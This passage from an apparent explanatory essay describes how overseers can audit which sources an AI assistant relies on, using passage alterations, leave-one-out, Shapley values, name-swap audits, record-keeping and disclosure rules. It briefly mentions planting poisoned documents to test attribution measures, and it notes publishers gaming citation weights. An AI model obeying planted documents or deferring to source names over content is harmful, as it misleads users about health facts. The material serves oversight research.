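An overseer can test whether a model relied on its sources by changing what they say. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the new answer gave the false number, the model had used the passages. If it still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

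By this measure, the smallest of six open models drew 1.2% of its claims from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B drew 15.7%. The four largest models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims from the passages. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally used their memory more, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the rate for current commercial assistants is unknown.

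The result also depends on how implausible the false year is. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that would rely on the passage for a plausible date may reject an implausible one, and the test then counts its answer as coming from memory.

A standard support checker did no better than chance at finding the claims that came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model's habit of citing passages that agree with its answer. In their experiment, however, the altered passages contradicted those claims, so a better checker should have detected the contradiction. In ordinary use the passage would agree with the claim, so even a perfect support checker would approve the citation.

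### Removing one document at a time

A simpler test, called leave-one-out, removes one document at a time and measures how much the answer changes. According to *Jevidence* (2026), this takes one run with all the documents and one more for each removal, so ten documents require 11 runs.

The leave-one-out test can fail when two documents contain the same information. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of writing that ginkgo has no clear benefit if it receives no documents, and a 90% chance if it receives the health service's page, the Cochrane review or both. Removing either document leaves the chance at 90%, so each gets a score of zero, even though together they raise the chance by 30 percentage points.

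Such repetition is common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that for about one in five questions in a standard test, the needed fact also appeared outside the place marked as its source. They hid the marked place from four models, then hid every copy they had found. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers after the first change but only 53% after the second. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of correct answers depended on the fact but not on the marked place. Each figure comes from only 25 to 32 questions.

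Hiding every copy of a fact shows that an answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. An overseer using this method may not be able to tell whether the model took a claim from the ginkgo seller or from a forum post that repeats it.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit among documents. Imagine adding the documents to the prompt one by one, and recording how much each raises the probability of the answer. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

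φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier documents + i) − v(earlier documents)]

Here v is the probability of the answer given those documents. In the ginkgo example, whichever document comes first adds 0.30 and the other adds nothing. Each document's average is therefore 0.15, and the two averages add up to the full 0.30.

This is better than two zeros, but copying still lowers each page's score. If five pages contained the same information, each would get only 0.06. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents this as an advantage when dividing payments among publishers, because it rewards original material. It is a drawback for an overseer, because a claim that came entirely from sellers could look as if no seller had much influence. An overseer who can identify the copies can solve this by adding up their values.

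The calculation also takes much more compute as documents are added, because it needs a result for every combination of them. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes it as feasible only for a small number of documents. Other methods use less compute by estimating the contributions from a sample. ContextCite removes random parts of the documents and fits a simple formula to the results. AT2 learns to predict the effect of such removals from the model's attention weights.

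One way to test any of these methods is to plant a false document that changes the answer and see whether the method identifies it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) uses such poisoned documents to test its measure, the Influence Score.

It is harder to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory. In the ginkgo example, the assistant had a 60% chance of giving the answer without any documents. Dividing up the other 30 points can't show whether a particular answer would have come from memory anyway. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods for distinguishing claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. Given one claim of each kind, leave-one-out ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, did so 51% of the time.

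The best methods reached 79%. They compared the model's confidence in the disputed word with and without the passages, which requires probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. Even then, at most 45% of the claims that the researchers' own detector flagged came from memory. The detector mostly measured whether the model could produce a claim without the passages, and models that can do so often still follow the document. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

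An overseer often can't tell which source the model relied on for a single answer. They can more easily measure how a source's name or content affects the model's choices over many answers.

### A worked audit

Suppose an overseer wants to know how much a health assistant defers to the name of a national health service. The numbers below are invented.

1. Collect 200 treatment questions with well-established answers. For each, prepare a test page with the right answer and a page from a general health site that contradicts it.
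2. Give the assistant both pages, with the test page under the health service's name, and record which page's claim the answer adopts.
3. Repeat every question with the test page under the name of a private clinic. Keep the wording, the order of the pages and everything else the same.

The assistant chooses the test page in 120 of the 200 runs under the health service's name (60%) and in 70 of the 200 under the clinic's name (35%). The difference is 25 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

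0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.25 ± 0.095

or roughly 15 to 35 points. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference.

Abbas and colleagues at first changed the year in each passage but not in its title, so a model could still read the original year. Fixing this roughly halved the estimate of how often models used their memory. In this audit, the overseer therefore has to change the organisation's name in the title, the web address and the text.

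The overseer should record the claim in an answer as well as the citation, because a label can affect them differently. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, told models whether a human or a language model had written each document, then swapped the labels. In one test with Mistral 7B, the share of citations that pointed to a relevant document fell from 53.4% to 44.0%, while the share of correct answers barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.2%.

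Repeated runs also help, because a model's citations can vary even when its input doesn't. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same material again and found that its decision whether to cite a given page changed 15% of the time. But repeating a few questions many times can't replace asking many different ones. If the 200 runs came from a handful of questions and contained only as much information as 50 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 6 to 44 points.

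### A true page and a false page

The 25-point difference doesn't show that the assistant is doing anything wrong, because favouring the health service is reasonable when two pages are otherwise equally convincing. The overseer therefore repeats the audit with a false version of the test page, and this time the other page is right. The table shows two possible results for assistants that behaved identically in the first audit.

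| Test page | Chosen under the health service's name | Chosen under the clinic's name | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| True version, both assistants | 120 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 25 points |
| False version, assistant A | 110 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 25 points |
| False version, assistant B | 30 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 5 points |

Assistant A chooses the page only 5 points less often when it is false, whether the page carries the health service's name or the clinic's. The 95% interval for this drop is about −2 to 12 points, so A may not be responding to the content at all. It chooses the health service's false page more often than the clinic's true one, which suggests that it defers strongly to the name.

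Assistant B chooses the health service's page 45 points less often when the page is false than when it is true. For the clinic's page, the drop is 25 points. The health service's name still makes B more likely to choose a true page but has little effect when the page is false, which is closer to how a careful reader would choose.

B might have done well because it remembered the right answers, not because it read the pages carefully. The overseer can check this by asking B all 200 questions without any documents, then looking separately at the ones it got wrong. The overseer can also use facts that B can't have learned, such as the results of a very recent trial. The false page also has to contain a detectable mistake, such as a conclusion that contradicts the trial figures it quotes, because otherwise even a careful reader couldn't tell that it was false.

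Some models may detect that a passage has been altered. When Abbas and colleagues changed years in the passages, about a quarter of Qwen2.5 14B's records gave the false year but added that the source seemed wrong, along with the year the model had learned in training. An overseer should count such answers separately, because warning about a source differs from choosing another page without saying so.

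The full audit takes 800 runs, or 1,000 if it also includes asking the questions without documents. That is few enough to repeat the audit whenever the company changes the model.

### What each overseer can see

Anyone who can supply documents to a model can run this audit, but the result may not apply to the public product, which chooses its own documents and may have different instructions. An overseer with more access to the product can test the model under conditions closer to those of real use.

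| Overseer | What they can see | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every record the company keeps, and the model's internal activity | Any change to documents, names, weights or the model |
| Regulator | The public product, and records that the law or the company lets it obtain | The public product, and tests that the company runs on request |
| Outside researcher | Answers, citations and, with some developer tools, the pages consulted | Repeated questions, and their own documents in the developer version |

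To reconstruct an answer, an overseer would need these records:

- *Searches*: whether the system searched at all, and the exact queries. In one study that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs.
- *Retrieved list*: every page the search step found, with its ranking score and position, including pages that never reached the model.
- *Source weights*: any priors, blocked domains or lists of approved organisations in force at the time.
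- *Page text*: the exact passages the model received, because the live page may have changed since.
- *Model version*: the model, its instructions and its settings.
- *Output*: the answer and its citations.

Together, the records separate the stages at which a source can gain or lose. The chance that an answer cites a particular page is

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

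A health service that rarely appears in answers might have a problem at any of these stages, and each needs a different repair.

Selvam and Ghosh show how useful complete records can be. They saved every message and search result from a GPT-5.4 agent's work on 129 questions, then changed one thing at a time and had the model write only the final answer again. They used a hash, a short code calculated from the text, to confirm that nothing else had changed. In the original searches, the model cited first-ranked pages 42 points more often than fifth-ranked ones. But moving a page above its competitor made it only about 8 points more likely to be cited in the main test, and no more likely in a second test with new pairs. Someone who had only the original answers could easily have blamed the model for a difference that seems to come mostly from which pages rank first.

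Better record-keeping can't fully document a model's source weights. A company can hand over the priors its engineers wrote down, but not the preferences the model learned in training, which only tests like the name swap can reveal.

Records of health questions also raise a privacy problem, because the questions can reveal people's illnesses. Overseers can avoid much of this problem by using test questions and asking the company to keep full records only for those.

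### What companies and the law provide

Company disclosures are more useful for checking whether a source supports an answer than whether the model relied on it. A researcher can check citations with the developer tools described earlier, but these tools don't show how the system scored the pages. Microsoft has published the principles behind Copilot Health's list of approved organisations, but not the list.

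In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives overseers more power over the largest online platforms and search engines, which have included Google Search since 2023. Under Article 40, regulators can require these companies to explain how their algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, including harm to public health. This could cover how a search engine chooses health sources. But the Act doesn't specifically require companies to keep the list of sources retrieved for each answer, so the list may no longer exist when a researcher requests it. These rules don't apply to smaller assistants.

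### Would publishing source weights help people game them?

A company could object that the ginkgo seller could use a public list of source weights to decide where to buy influence. If a news site that carries sponsored articles had a weight of 0.9, the seller would know to place an article there.

The objection is strongest for features that are easy to copy. When Selvam and Ghosh gave GPT-5.4 a version of a page with headings and lists instead of plain prose, the model cited the page about 0.5 more times per answer, although it wasn't clearly more likely to cite the page at all. A publisher who learned that a system cited pages with headings more often could quickly add them without improving the evidence.

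The case for keeping the weights secret is much weaker for features that are hard to fake, such as a pharmacist's approval that the system confirms. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because outsiders can estimate the weights by testing the system repeatedly. A supplement company can pay for thousands of runs, while a small patients' charity probably can't, so secrecy may favour the publishers that developers most want to keep out.

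A sensible compromise would be for companies to publish their criteria, their approved organisations and the results of name-swap audits. They could show only regulators and approved auditors the exact weights for easily copied features and their methods for detecting fakes. The seller couldn't get onto the list of approved organisations just by reading it, but a charity missing from it could ask why, and a doctor who found the sponsored news site on it could report the site.
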